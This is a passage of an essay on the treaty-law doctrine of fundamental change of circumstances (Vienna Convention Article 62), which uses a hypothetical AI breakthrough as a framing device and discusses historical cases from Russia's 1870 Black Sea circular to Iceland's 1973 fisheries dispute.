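# Fundamental change of circumstances as a legal ground for leaving treaties after an AI breakthrough

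## The rule that treaties bind and its exception for changed circumstances

Treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law, bind their parties, who must perform them in good faith. Lawyers call this basic rule *pacta sunt servanda*. As an exception, a state may in some cases end, leave or suspend a treaty when the conditions on which it rested have changed fundamentally. The older Latin name for this exception is *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". Its modern form is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties.

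An "AI breakthrough" here means a jump in AI capability large enough to shift military or economic power between states. Suppose that a state acquires a decisive AI capability, or learns that a rival has one, and announces that a treaty no longer binds it because circumstances have fundamentally changed since it signed. The treaty might be an old one about arms or trade, or a new one that limits AI itself. Would the argument succeed in law, and what would it achieve if no court could enforce the answer? The state making the argument may have gained power from the breakthrough and could now safely drop a restraint, or it may have lost power and now find the same restraint dangerous. Article 62 sets the same tests in both cases.

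The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts codifications of international law, wrote most of the text. *Law of treaties*, the Commission's summary of that work, records that the Commission made the subject a priority at its first session in 1949. Four successive special rapporteurs (J. L. Brierly, Hersch Lauterpacht, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock) led the drafting, which ended in 1966. A conference of states in Vienna turned the draft into the Convention in 1968 and 1969, and it came into force on 27 January 1980.

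### The lawful ways out

Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. Termination ends the treaty for all parties. Withdrawal removes one party and leaves the treaty in force among the rest. Suspension pauses performance while the treaty stays in existence, and the parties must meanwhile refrain from acts that would obstruct its resumption. None of the three undoes rights or situations that have already arisen from performing the treaty.

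There are five main routes.

1. The treaty's own terms. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice. Arms control treaties often have a supreme-interests clause, a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events that have jeopardized a party's supreme interests. Where a treaty is silent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice.
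2. Consent. All the parties together may end a treaty, or release one of their number, at any time.
3. Material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Under Article 60 the other party to a two-party treaty may then end or suspend it. In a larger treaty the remaining parties must be unanimous to end it, though a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it towards the state in default.
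4. Impossibility. Article 61 applies when something indispensable to performance has permanently disappeared. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) gives as examples the submergence of an island, the drying up of a river and the destruction of a dam.
5. Fundamental change of circumstances, under Article 62.

Two related defences, necessity and countermeasures, can justify breaking a treaty obligation but do not end the treaty. Necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation to guard against a grave and imminent peril. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take as a proportionate response to another state's breach.

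The Commission expected states to use the fifth route rarely. It observed that most modern treaties run for short or renewable terms or allow a party to leave on notice, and a party that can leave can also press the others to revise. That left a few cases in which a state is stuck with outdated and burdensome terms and its partner refuses to discuss them.

### Why the drafters kept the exception

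The Commission thought it dangerous to offer no legal remedy in those cases, because the dissatisfied state "might ultimately be driven to take action outside the law". It described the doctrine as a safety valve and as a way to induce the other party to compromise. It also acknowledged that the doctrine is risky, because circumstances are always changing, any state can allege that a change has made a treaty inapplicable, and no court has general compulsory jurisdiction to decide whether the allegation is true.

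In *Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances*, Árnadóttir (2016) describes widely differing views within the Commission. Paredes held that nobody could bind themselves forever, least of all states, since they last so long. Gros answered that anyone who cast doubt on the durability of treaties was helping to ruin international law, but he did not oppose the article.

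The traditional theory held that every perpetual treaty contains a tacit condition that it lasts only as long as circumstances stay the same. The Commission rejected this as a fiction, because in most cases the parties had given no thought to a change of circumstances and, if they had, would probably have dealt with it differently. The theory also invited abuse, since each state could give its own account of what it had silently assumed. The Commission therefore framed the exception as an objective rule of law, founded on equity and justice, and left the phrase "rebus sic stantibus" out of both the article and its title to avoid implying the old theory.

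The rule therefore no longer had to be limited to perpetual treaties. It could also apply to a treaty with a fixed term of ten or twenty years, and the Commission cited the "cataclysmic events of the present century" as proof of how much could change in that time.

The drafters also rephrased the exception in the negative. Their 1963 draft said that a state may invoke a fundamental change if certain conditions hold. The final text says that a state may *not* invoke one *unless* they hold, which puts the burden on the state that wants to leave. The International Law Commission explained that it chose the negative form to emphasize how exceptional the ground is. Venezuela proposed restoring the positive form at Vienna but withdrew its amendment after many states objected. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb 1969), a history of the drafting, reports that the United Kingdom, France,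 India and the Soviet Union were among them, and that France objected because the amendment would turn the exception into the rule.

### Article 62, test by test

The commentary, reprinted in the documents of the Vienna conference (United Nations, 1971), lists five conditions, all of which a state must meet.

The first is a change from the circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. If capable AI already exists when states sign a treaty, it is part of the original circumstances, and only later changes can count.

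The change must also be fundamental. In a 1957 report that Árnadóttir summarizes, Fitzmaurice called for an objective change in the facts surrounding the treaty, rather than a change in a party's attitude towards it. The Commission was sharply divided over whether a new government policy could ever qualify. Waldock's 1963 draft explicitly excluded changes in a state's policies or motives. Schwelb reports that Yasseen, the Iraqi member, objected by asking how a treaty of alliance could stay in force after a movement came to power in order to make its country non-aligned. Ago, the Italian member, replied that there would be no use in concluding treaties if a new policy were reason enough to escape them.

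The final text does not address changes of policy. In its commentary the Commission said that the definition of a fundamental change should be enough to exclude abusive attempts to end a treaty over a mere change of policy. Some members thought there might be an exception for alliances that a political realignment had made unacceptable to both sides. Schwelb remarked that such an exception would add almost nothing, because two parties who both want to end a treaty can agree to do so.

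The claim most likely to come up after an AI breakthrough is that the world in general has changed. In the same passage of the commentary, the Commission accepted that general changes outside the treaty might matter, but only if they altered a circumstance that had been an essential basis of the parties' consent.

The change must also be one "which was not foreseen by the parties". Fitzmaurice would have asked whether the parties could reasonably have anticipated it. Árnadóttir reads the final wording as more favourable to a state that wants to leave, because only actual awareness that the change would come seems to block the plea, not mere foreseeability. Nobody has settled how accurate the foresight must be, which matters a great deal for a technology that people have predicted loosely for decades.

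The wording also has a drafting flaw. Read literally, the article restricts only the use of *unforeseen* changes, so a foreseen change would not have to meet its conditions. Lissitzyn, an American scholar, noticed this in 1967, and the delegate Fleischhauer proposed a correction at Vienna, but the conference kept the wording. The literal reading makes no sense, and the commentary contradicts it. Article 32 of the Convention allows an interpreter to consult the drafting record when a text leads to a manifestly absurd result.

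It is harder to say whether the rule applies when the treaty itself deals with future change. The 1963 draft excluded changes that the parties foresaw and "for the consequences of which they have made provision". The Commission dropped those last words without recording why. Yasseen and the Yugoslav member, Bartoš, held that states could not contract out of the rule, and Bartoš feared that strong states would force such clauses on weak ones. Waldock thought it obvious that parties may make their own arrangements for changes they have foreseen. Gros pointed to economic treaties that already prescribed a remedy for serious disturbances, and argued that in such cases the remedy applies instead of the general rule. Schwelb sided with Waldock. Several important states opposed the rule even in its ordinary form, so they could hardly have accepted it as one that no treaty may set aside. Waldock's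 view seems right, and it means that negotiators who foresee a change can write their own rule for it.

The fourth condition is that the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to be bound. According to Árnadóttir, the invoking state can meet this condition by showing that the parties would have made a substantially different treaty had they known the circumstances would change. It need not show that they would have made no treaty at all. The preamble is often the best evidence of what the parties considered essential.

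The basis must also be shared. In 1904 Prussia ceded land to Bremen, which wanted to build ports there, and Bremen accepted a ban on fishing activities in the ceded territory. The First World War ruined the shipping prospects, and Bremen asked a German court to free it from the ban. The court refused in 1925. Árnadóttir reads the case as showing that a change in what had been essential to Bremen alone could not release it from a term that was essential to Prussia. The Commission concluded instead that a state may not use the doctrine to shed only the restrictive clauses of a bargain over territory. Either reading weakens the case of a state that wants to keep a treaty's benefits and drop its limits. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, reasoned similarly in 1932. France argued that changed circumstances had made the customs-free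 zones along its border with Switzerland obsolete, but the court agreed with Switzerland that the parties had not relied on those circumstances continuing.

The hardest condition to meet is the last one, that the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The Commission never explained how much transformation counts as radical. Japan wanted a standing body to rule on disputes over that phrase, and the Netherlands complained that nobody could know with certainty what "fundamental", "essential basis" or "radically" meant. Waldock invited the conference to find stricter words, but it only changed "scope" to "extent". Still, the rule clearly excludes treaties that the parties have fully carried out, because nothing remains to perform. It also requires the change of circumstances to transform what the parties must do, which Italy's delegate picked out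 as the new idea in the article.

Suppose two neighbours make a twenty-year agreement. One spends an hour each autumn clearing the ditch between their fields, and in return may drive home across the other's land. In the sixth year a landslip sends a stream down the ditch, and keeping it clear now takes an excavator every week. This change passes every test, because neither neighbour imagined it, both signed on the basis that the ditch carried rainwater, and the remaining work is nothing like what they agreed on. Suppose instead that there is no landslip, but a new public road gives the first neighbour another way home. The agreement is now a poor bargain and no longer serves its purpose for that neighbour, but the change fails the tests because the work is still an hour each autumn. A state that says AI has made a treaty pointless is, on the face of it, making the same argument as a neighbour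 who wants to leave the agreement because of the new road.

The International Court of Justice read the conditions strictly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea over the Danube dams. Pirim (2022), in *Uluslararası Andlaşmalar Hukukunda Değişim, İstikrar ve Değişim Yoluyla İstikrar*, contrasts the courts, which ask what expectations the parties shared, with states, which seem to plead their own vital interests. Yugoslavia had suggested that the article should mention threatened vital interests as a further condition for the invoking state to satisfy. The final text does not mention them, so even grave danger to a state is not in itself one of the tests.

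### Exclusions, suspension and delay

A state cannot use a change of circumstances to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, even if the change meets all five conditions. The Commission feared that the rule would otherwise become "a source of dangerous frictions", and it intended the exclusion to cover treaties that cede territory as well as those that draw a line. The United States wanted to extend the exclusion to any treaty establishing territorial status, but lost by 43 votes to 14. Other states wanted no exclusion at all. Twelve of 105 delegations did not accept Article 62 in the vote of 13 May 1969, which Árnadóttir attributes mainly to the boundary clause.

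A state also may not rely on a change that results from its own breach, whether of the treaty or of any other international obligation to another party. Waldock had first proposed to bar any change that the invoking state had caused or substantially contributed to. Schwelb records that Bartoš objected, using the example of a farming country that industrializes and then finds that its old trade treaties assume an agricultural economy. Such a country has changed its own circumstances but has done nothing wrong. Pakistan later proposed to exclude changes that a state had brought about deliberately, but the idea attracted little comment. The bar therefore covers only unlawful acts, so a state that builds a decisive AI system may still plead the resulting change if it broke no obligation to the other parties in doing so.

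The third paragraph of Article 62 lets a state that could end or leave a treaty suspend it instead, so the threshold is the same in either case. Canada and Finland proposed this at Vienna, and the principle passed by 31 votes to 26, with 28 abstentions. Waldock had doubts because an option to suspend might suggest that the change need not be quite fundamental. The drafting committee instead saw suspension as a gentler remedy that leaves room to renegotiate.

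Under Article 44, a state must normally invoke the change against the whole treaty. It may invoke the change against particular clauses only if those clauses are separable, they were not essential to the other parties' consent, and it would not be unjust to keep performing the rest. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts loses the right to invoke the change if it agrees that the treaty continues or acts as though it does. France's long delay counted against it in the 1932 case. A government that keeps applying a treaty for years while it watches AI transform the military balance weakens its own case for leaving.

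### Notice, objection and conciliation

A fundamental change ends a treaty only if a state invokes it, following the procedure in Articles 65 to 68. The state must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. They then have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency". The Convention does not define that phrase, and a government alarmed by a rival's AI would use it. If nobody objects, the state may carry out the measure through a formal instrument, ordinarily signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It may revoke the notice or the instrument at any time before it takes effect.

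If another party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and court proceedings. After twelve months without a solution, either side may ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to set up a conciliation commission. Each side appoints two conciliators within 60 days, and those four have another 60 days to choose a chairman. The commission issues a non-binding report within twelve months of its formation. If every stage takes the maximum time, the report comes about two and a half years after the notice.

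Many governments wanted a stronger procedure for settling disputes over Article 62 than the Convention provides. Denmark argued that a state should be able to invoke the article only if it was willing to submit the dispute to a tribunal, and thirteen states jointly proposed conciliation commissions backed by arbitral tribunals. The Convention gives the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction only over disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. Disputes over Article 62 go no further than conciliation unless the parties have separately accepted a court or an arbitrator. In 1966, before the conference added the conciliation stage, the International Law Commission wrote that in a deadlock each government would have to assess the situation "and to act as good faith demands". Governments are in much the same position after conciliation, because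 the resulting report is not binding.

### States outside the Convention and duties outside the treaty

The United Nations' record of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lists 119 parties, and not every leading AI power is among them. The Convention also applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them. Other cases depend on whether the same rule exists in customary international law, which binds states through general practice accepted as law, whatever treaties they have signed.

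The rule on changed circumstances reflects customary law, at least in its main lines. In 1966 the Commission found considerable evidence of the principle in custom, but noted that the International Court had not yet committed itself. The Court has since done so. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, cites its decisions of 1973 and 1997 as authority that Articles 61 and 62 both reflect custom, and so apply even when a party to the treaty in dispute never joined the Convention. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* also treats the rule as well established in custom and usable only in exceptional circumstances.

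The Convention's rule may not match the older custom exactly. Árnadóttir says the drafters departed from custom in two ways: they extended the rule to treaties of limited duration, and they excluded treaties that establish boundaries. A state outside the Convention could try to argue from the older version, though for most treaties the result would be the same. The conciliation procedure exists only by agreement, so a state that has not joined the Convention has no duty under it to appear before a commission.

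Customary law also limits what a successful plea can achieve. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by any duty in it that international law imposes independently. For example, a state that withdraws from a treaty on the conduct of war still may not target civilians, because custom forbids it. But custom sets no numerical ceiling on missiles, so a ceiling set by a treaty ends when the treaty does.

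## Powerful states as their own judges: Russia in 1870 and the United States in 1941

Powerful states pleaded changed circumstances long before anyone codified the rule, usually with no court to judge them. Paul (1970), in *The Doctrine “rebus sic stantibus” in International Treaties*, cites a dispute between Queen Elizabeth I of England and the Netherlands as one of the oldest cases. The Dutch rejected her argument as unsound in law but released her from her obligations, "being afraid to anger so mighty a princess". Russia nearly got the same result three centuries later, in a dispute that was partly about a new military technology.

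### Russia and the Black Sea

The Treaty of Paris of 30 March 1856 ended the Crimean War, which Russia had lost, and disarmed Russia in the Black Sea. When rumours of a Russian challenge reached London in November 1870, the London Times' *Russia and the Treaties of 1856* restated the terms. Article 11 opened the sea to the merchant ships of every nation and permanently closed it to warships. Article 13 barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on its coast. A separate convention between those two states, annexed to the treaty, let each keep a few small warships there, and Article 14 required the assent of all the signatories to cancel or alter that arrangement. The treaty therefore clearly did not allow Russia to withdraw from these terms unilaterally.

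On 31 October 1870 the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, sent a circular to the other powers announcing that the Tsar no longer considered himself bound by the clauses of the 1856 treaty that limited his rights in the Black Sea. *Russia and the Treaty of 1856*, in the London Times, summarized the circular at length two weeks later. Gorchakov gave three kinds of reason, only one of which was clearly a change of circumstances.

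The technological change was the ironclad, a warship protected by metal armour. The circular said that when the powers made the treaty, the ironclad had been "an unknown and unforeseen contrivance". Russia was already inferior at sea, and ironclads had widened the gap. This argument is the nearest nineteenth-century equivalent of a state saying that AI has overturned the military balance behind a treaty. Under the modern tests in Article 62, Russia could have argued that its own safety was part of the basis of the bargain, since Gorchakov claimed that the powers had neutralized the sea partly to shield Russia from attack. It would have had much more trouble showing a radical transformation of its obligations. Ironclads made Russia's promise more dangerous to keep, but they did not change its obligation to keep only a few small ships in the Black Sea.

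Gorchakov also complained that others had broken the settlement. He said that Moldavia and Wallachia, two principalities whose status the treaty had fixed, had united and taken a foreign prince, with the consent of the Ottoman government and the connivance of the great powers. Foreign warships had entered the Straits on various pretexts, and whole squadrons had entered the Black Sea. Today these accusations would fall under Article 60, on material breach, which would not have let Russia alone cancel the terms for everyone.

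His remaining complaint was that neutralization had never protected Russia. The Ottomans could keep an unlimited fleet just outside the Black Sea, Britain and France could mass squadrons in the Mediterranean, and the Straits were closed to warships only in peacetime. But all of this was already true when Russia signed, so it shows that the bargain was bad for Russia, not that circumstances had changed.

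Russia also wanted to drop only the terms that hurt it. The Tsar said he still adhered to the general principles of the 1856 treaty, and he offered the Sultan the same freedom in the Black Sea that he claimed for himself. Today the Vienna Convention's rule on separable clauses would probably prevent this, because Article 14 of the treaty is good evidence that the other parties considered these terms essential.

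The timing does not fit Russia's stated reasons either. Ironclads and the union of the principalities were both years old by 1870. The change that autumn was Prussia's defeat of France, one of the powers that had imposed the terms. According to the encyclopedia article *Treaty of London (1871)*, the Prussian leader Bismarck prompted the move to keep Russia neutral in the war. *Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization*, from Russia's Presidential Library, calls repealing the clauses the main purpose of Russian policy in the third quarter of the century, and says that an isolated and militarily backward Russia could pursue it only by diplomacy. So Russia wanted repeal well before it had the opportunity, and made the legal argument when the opportunity came.

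Other governments objected more to Russia's method than to its aim. According to a telegram that the London Times printed on 19 November under the heading *The Treaty of 1856*, a semi-official Vienna publication held that Russia would have obtained a satisfactory revision if it had simply asked its co-signatories. Gorchakov replied to such criticism that Russia would have preferred to consult them, but events had prevented it. The British foreign secretary, Earl Granville, answered him in a dispatch of 28 November, preserved in the National Library of New Zealand's *Lord Granville’s Reply to Prince Gortschakoff*. Granville acknowledged that proposals for a congress on other European questions had come to nothing, but he had nothing to add to Britain's declared position on the question of international law.

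The powers met in London in January 1871, on Germany's initiative. On 17 January the representatives of Germany, Britain, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia and the Ottoman Empire declared it an essential principle of international law that no power can free itself from a treaty, or modify its terms, without the consent of the other parties. Russia signed the declaration even though it had just done what the declaration ruled out. On 13 March the same powers and France signed a new treaty that removed the restrictions on Russian warships and arsenals in the Black Sea.

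Lawyers have disagreed about what the London settlement proves. As Paul reports, Schwarzenberger thought that the powers had recognized changed circumstances as a ground for ending a treaty and had denied only that a state could act on it unilaterally. Frangulis cited the declaration as authority against unilateral withdrawal. Schwarzenberger's reading depends mostly on what the powers did, since the declaration does not mention changed circumstances. The new treaty fits his reading, but the powers could equally have signed it because they did not want to fight Russia over the Black Sea while France was beaten.

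The October circular had no legal effect, and Russia was released only when the other parties consented in March. But politically the circular forced them to choose between a confrontation and a conference, and Russia regained its rights in less than five months. The other powers gained a negotiated treaty that preserved the rule that states need consent to leave, though they had to give that consent to a state that had not waited for it.

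Austria-Hungary had signed the 1871 declaration, but in October 1908 it announced that it would annex Bosnia and Herzegovina, two Ottoman provinces that the 1878 Treaty of Berlin had only placed under its control. It cited political changes in the Balkans and the Young Turk revolution in the Ottoman Empire. The British prime minister, Asquith, repeated the declaration's principle in protest, saying that no state had the right to change the conditions of a treaty by itself.

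### Roosevelt and the load line

The American case involved a more routine treaty, the *International Convention Respecting Load Lines, 1930* (1930). A load line is a mark on a ship's hull that shows how deep the ship may sit in the water when loaded. Governments agreed to survey and mark merchant ships on international voyages, to respect limits that varied by sea zone and season, and to let officials in foreign ports check for overloading.

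In May 1941 President Franklin D. Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency (*Proclaiming That an Unlimited National Emergency Confronts This Country*, Federal Register, 1941). The United States was not yet at war, but it was short of shipping and was sending aid to Britain. On 9 August Roosevelt proclaimed that "changed conditions" gave the country the right to treat the Load Line Convention as inoperative while the emergency lasted.

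He relied on an opinion by Francis Biddle, the acting Attorney General. Biddle reasoned that, under a well-established principle, a treaty ceases to bind when the basic conditions on which it was founded have essentially changed, and that suspension was therefore "the unquestioned right of a state adversely affected". This went much further than Article 62 later would, because Biddle let the affected state decide for itself that the conditions had changed, without the agreement of the other parties or a tribunal's ruling.

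Under Article 25 of the Convention, a government that had been bound for five years could withdraw by sending a notice to London, which took effect twelve months later. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *International Load Line Convention* (1930), an annotated copy of the text, dates the Convention's entry into force to 1 January 1933, so a state bound from the start could have given notice from the beginning of 1938. A notice sent on the day of Roosevelt's proclamation would have released the United States permanently, but not until August 1942. Invoking changed circumstances instead released it immediately and let it return to the Convention later without having to rejoin.

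Scholars disagreed about whether a state may use the doctrine when the treaty already allows it to withdraw. Of those Paul surveys, Verdross thought it may not, while Guggenheim disagreed. Verdross's view is more convincing for a state that is merely impatient, since the parties chose the notice period to stop each other from leaving overnight. His rule would be harsh in an emergency that could not wait a year, but Biddle did not have to show that the United States faced one.

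The American international lawyer Herbert Briggs attacked the opinion in *The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942), an article in the *American Journal of International Law* that went through Biddle's authorities one by one. Biddle had quoted the British lawyer John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that no state may rescind its obligations by a unilateral declaration and that the plea needs either the assent of all interested parties or a tribunal's decision. Biddle also cited an edition of Oppenheim's textbook that had not yet come out. Neither the corresponding passage in the existing edition nor the pages he cited from McNair's *Law of Treaties* supported him.

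Briggs also had doubts about the facts. He could not work out which sixteen maritime states Biddle's opinion referred to, and he found it unclear whether the government was responding to a shortage at home or to its policy of aiding Britain. American tankers were carrying oil up the Atlantic coast from the Gulf and the Caribbean, and other ships then took it on to Britain. Tankers moving between American ports were not on international voyages, so the Convention had never applied to them. The government had also already relaxed the domestic load line rules for coastal shipping. Briggs added that writers usually treated the doctrine as a ground for ending a treaty, not for suspending one, but Article 62 later allowed both.

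Washington did consult other governments. The State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency*, a list of its diplomatic papers, includes telegrams exchanged with the embassy in London in July and a message to the embassy in Cuba on 1 August. The department said that eight American republics, among them Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, had agreed to the suspension. As Briggs pointed out, their agreement did not satisfy Article 20, which required every party to accept a modification, and neither Biddle nor Roosevelt claimed that it did. However, requiring every government's acceptance was hardly workable in 1941, with much of Europe under occupation.

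A court applying Article 62 would probably have ruled against the United States. The government could have argued that the parties had assumed peacetime commerce. The war had upset that assumption, but anyone in 1930 could have imagined a war at sea. The duty itself was also the same in wartime, since a captain still had to stop loading when the water reached the mark.

The suspension worked. No court considered the question, and Briggs's criticism of the law did not affect the outcome. The U.S. Coast Guard (1946) described the emergency rules for foreign voyages as having "permitted the deeper loading of vessels under certain conditions". They lasted until Truman (1945), in *Revocation proclamation suspending international load lines convention*, declared that the suspension was "no longer necessary or desirable" and restored the Convention from 1 January 1946. The U.S. government had decided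 for itself both when circumstances changed and when they returned to normal. Russia had to attend a conference and sign a statement of the rule it had broken to make its release secure, whereas the United States wanted only a temporary release from a technical treaty and had lined up friendly governments first. Its success is evidence of how little resistance that kind of request meets.

### The theory of vital interests

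Biddle presented his rule as settled law, but claims like his and Gorchakov's also drew on a theory under which a great power had to show little. In this theory, a treaty yields when performing it would make a state sacrifice its self-preservation or vital development. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, traces the theory to Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who thought that a contract loses its force if carrying it out would ruin the state. In 1880 the Austrian lawyer Georg Jellinek connected the idea to fundamental rights that every state supposedly has, above all a right to preserve itself. Erich Kaufmann developed it in his 1911 work on the nature of international law and the *rebus sic stantibus* clause.

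Some German writers had gone further. Treitschke held that a state could ask to end a treaty that no longer matched political conditions and, if its partner refused, go to war to find out whether their relative strength had changed. Others disagreed, including Liszt, who criticized Bismarck's claim that every treaty implicitly contains the clause, because in that general form it amounted to a denial of international law.

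The theory would be stricter than Article 62 if an impartial judge applied it, because few changes threaten a state's existence. The British jurist James Brierly thought such cases so rare as to be negligible. But the theory hardly limits a state that wants to leave and judges its own case, because a government can call almost any serious interest vital. Hersch Lauterpacht, later one of the International Law Commission's rapporteurs on treaties, observed in 1933 that self-preservation had obviously not been at stake on the rare occasions when states broke treaties in the name of the doctrine. Usually the balance of power had changed, so that a state could now ignore a burdensome promise without being punished.

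Lauterpacht's remark describes Russia in 1870 well, and it would also describe a state that gained military superiority from an AI breakthrough and then announced that its old arms limits were obsolete. A state that had fallen behind would have a more serious claim under Kaufmann's theory, because it might really be in danger. It would still have to show that the danger came from keeping the treaty rather than from the rival's technology.

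States continued to argue in this way after 1945. In March 1966 President de Gaulle told the United States that France's military arrangements with NATO were no longer justified because of changes since 1949, including the development of France's own forces. France left the integrated commands and announced that it would end five related bilateral agreements. Iceland later invoked its vital interests in a dispute over fishing limits. In 1973 the International Court of Justice described the idea that changes are fundamental if they threaten a state's vital interests as the traditional view. By then the Vienna Convention had adopted a test based on the parties' shared assumptions and the content of their obligations.

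### Has the theory come back?

Kulaga argues that some recent state practice points to a return of the vital-interests theory, and of the related claim that a change in domestic policy or a new constitution can release a state from a treaty. His first example comes from the British debate over leaving the European Union. In March 2019 the Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, was discussing the proposed arrangement to avoid a hard border in Ireland when he told Parliament that a state may withdraw from a treaty "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests". He treated this as another way of describing changed circumstances. Kulaga cautions against reading much into remarks made to a political audience. Cox was also describing a possible future exit from negotiated terms that were not yet in force. Britain would find it hard to call a change unforeseen after its chief legal adviser had discussed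 it in public before the treaty took effect.

The constitutional cases are weaker than they first appear, because a doubtful plea can succeed when nobody wants to keep the treaty. In 2001 Poland explicitly and successfully used Article 62, citing its 1997 constitution, to end seven old agreements on cultural and scientific cooperation with communist-era partners. Cambodia and Mongolia accepted the claim; Laos, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not object; and Cuba thought that its agreement had ended for other reasons.

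In 2010 a Kenyan minister argued that a new constitution justified leaving the International Criminal Court. In 2013 Kenya's National Assembly passed a motion urging withdrawal because of a change in government, but Kenya remained a member. In Ecuador, the Constitutional Court and later the National Assembly held that the 2008 constitution was a fundamental change that justified ending an investment treaty with Chile, but the president used the treaty's withdrawal clause to end it in May 2017. Kulaga doubts whether the Ecuadorian termination counts as practice under Article 62. He has similar doubts about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which also relied on a withdrawal clause.

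Two cases support Kulaga's argument. In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium that neither country still needed for defence, citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, listed American sanctions, the expansion of NATO's military infrastructure and the growing number of American troops near Russia's border. Kulaga takes this as an appeal to self-preservation, which is plausible, though Lavrov's list is mainly a complaint about hostile policy. None of the items changed what Russia had to do with its plutonium. The United States regretted the suspension and replied that continuing the agreement was in both countries' interests. Russia stopped carrying out the agreement anyway, and in 2023 it also suspended New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

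Denmark came closer to Kaufmann's language. A 2017 bill included an "emergency brake" that, if too many people arrived at once, would let the government set aside European rules on which country handles an asylum claim. Denmark was outside the ordinary European Union system on asylum, so it was bound to those rules by an international agreement. The minister explained that unforeseen changes can release a state when performance seriously threatens its existence or welfare, and cited the *rebus sic stantibus* clause. Parliament passed the bill that May despite criticism from the United Nations refugee agency. The law was meant for a future crisis, and passing it did not itself suspend any obligation.

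Kulaga therefore shows that governments still find the old vocabulary useful, but not that the law has changed. Under the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, later practice can settle the meaning of an article if it establishes that the parties agree on that meaning. A suspension that the other party opposed and a reserve power in one country's asylum law fall well short of showing such agreement. Kulaga acknowledges that the practice does not show whether states want a danger to vital interests to be an additional condition or a replacement for the existing ones. Belarus had proposed something like an additional condition at Vienna, which would have made the rule even narrower.

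He opposes the second, partly because the United Nations system of collective security should make states rely less on their own judgement of danger. That reason is weakest for the states most likely to win an AI race. The United States, Russia and China can each veto Security Council action, so a rival that feared their AI could not count on the Council to restrain them.

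## Iceland's fishing limits, 1973: new technology as a changed circumstance

Russia's argument about ironclads never came before a court, but a century later the International Court of Justice ruled on a similar argument by Iceland about fishing fleets. *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) explains how a new technology must affect a treaty before a state can use that technology as a reason to leave.

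### The 1961 bargain

Iceland's economy depended on fishing, and from 1948 its government sought control of all fishing above its continental shelf, the shallow seabed around the island. Its exclusive fishing zone was then only three miles wide, under a 1901 treaty between Britain and Denmark, which ruled Iceland when the treaty was made. Iceland left the treaty lawfully by giving the two years' notice it required, then claimed four miles in 1952 and twelve in 1958. British trawlers kept fishing inside the twelve miles under Royal Navy protection, and the Icelandic coastguard clashed with the British.

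The two governments settled the dispute on 11 March 1961 through an exchange of notes, a treaty in the form of two matching letters. Britain dropped its objection to the twelve-mile zone and accepted, with four changes, the baselines from which Iceland measured it. In return, British boats could fish in parts of the outer six miles for three more years. Iceland would keep working towards control of the whole shelf, as its parliament, the Althing, had resolved in 1959. But it had to give Britain six months' notice of any extension, and if the two disagreed about it, either government could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under what lawyers call a compromissory clause.

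Britain had insisted on that clause. Iceland preferred arbitration, and until February 1961 it resisted wording that let either government go to the Court alone. Unlike the 1901 treaty, the notes contained no provision for either side to withdraw by giving notice.

### Iceland's argument

In July 1971 the Icelandic government announced that it would end the agreement and extend its limit to 50 nautical miles by September 1972. Britain answered that neither side could end the agreement alone, and in April 1972 it applied to the Court. Iceland refused to appear. Its foreign minister wrote that the agreement had already ended, that the vital interests of the Icelandic people were at stake, and that Iceland would not consent to any case about its fishing limits.

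The Court can decide a case when one side stays away, but it must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide. It therefore pieced together Iceland's objections from letters, speeches and an official booklet that the foreign minister had enclosed. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the former rapporteur and by then one of the judges, complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1973) that Iceland was getting nearly all the benefit of appearing while remaining free to reject the result.

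Iceland's main factual claim was that new technology let fishing fleets catch far more than before. It said that foreign boats were exploiting the waters around Iceland more heavily, and that a further increase would endanger the stocks on which the country depended. In an August 1971 note to Britain, the government said that holding back from a wider limit had become "excessively onerous". Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, the only judge to vote against the Court's decision, accepted this argument. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo* (1973), he wrote that modern trawlers with sophisticated gear could fundamentally change a coastal state's situation.

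Britain disputed the facts, saying that each trawler had become more efficient but the national fleets fishing off Iceland had fewer of them, so the total catch of bottom-living fish had changed little since 1960.

Iceland would also have had trouble showing that nobody foresaw the change, because its government had argued when presenting the 1948 conservation law that protection should expand "in proportion to the growing efficiency of fishing equipment". It might still have argued in 1972 that it had not expected such a large improvement in equipment. The Court did not address this question.

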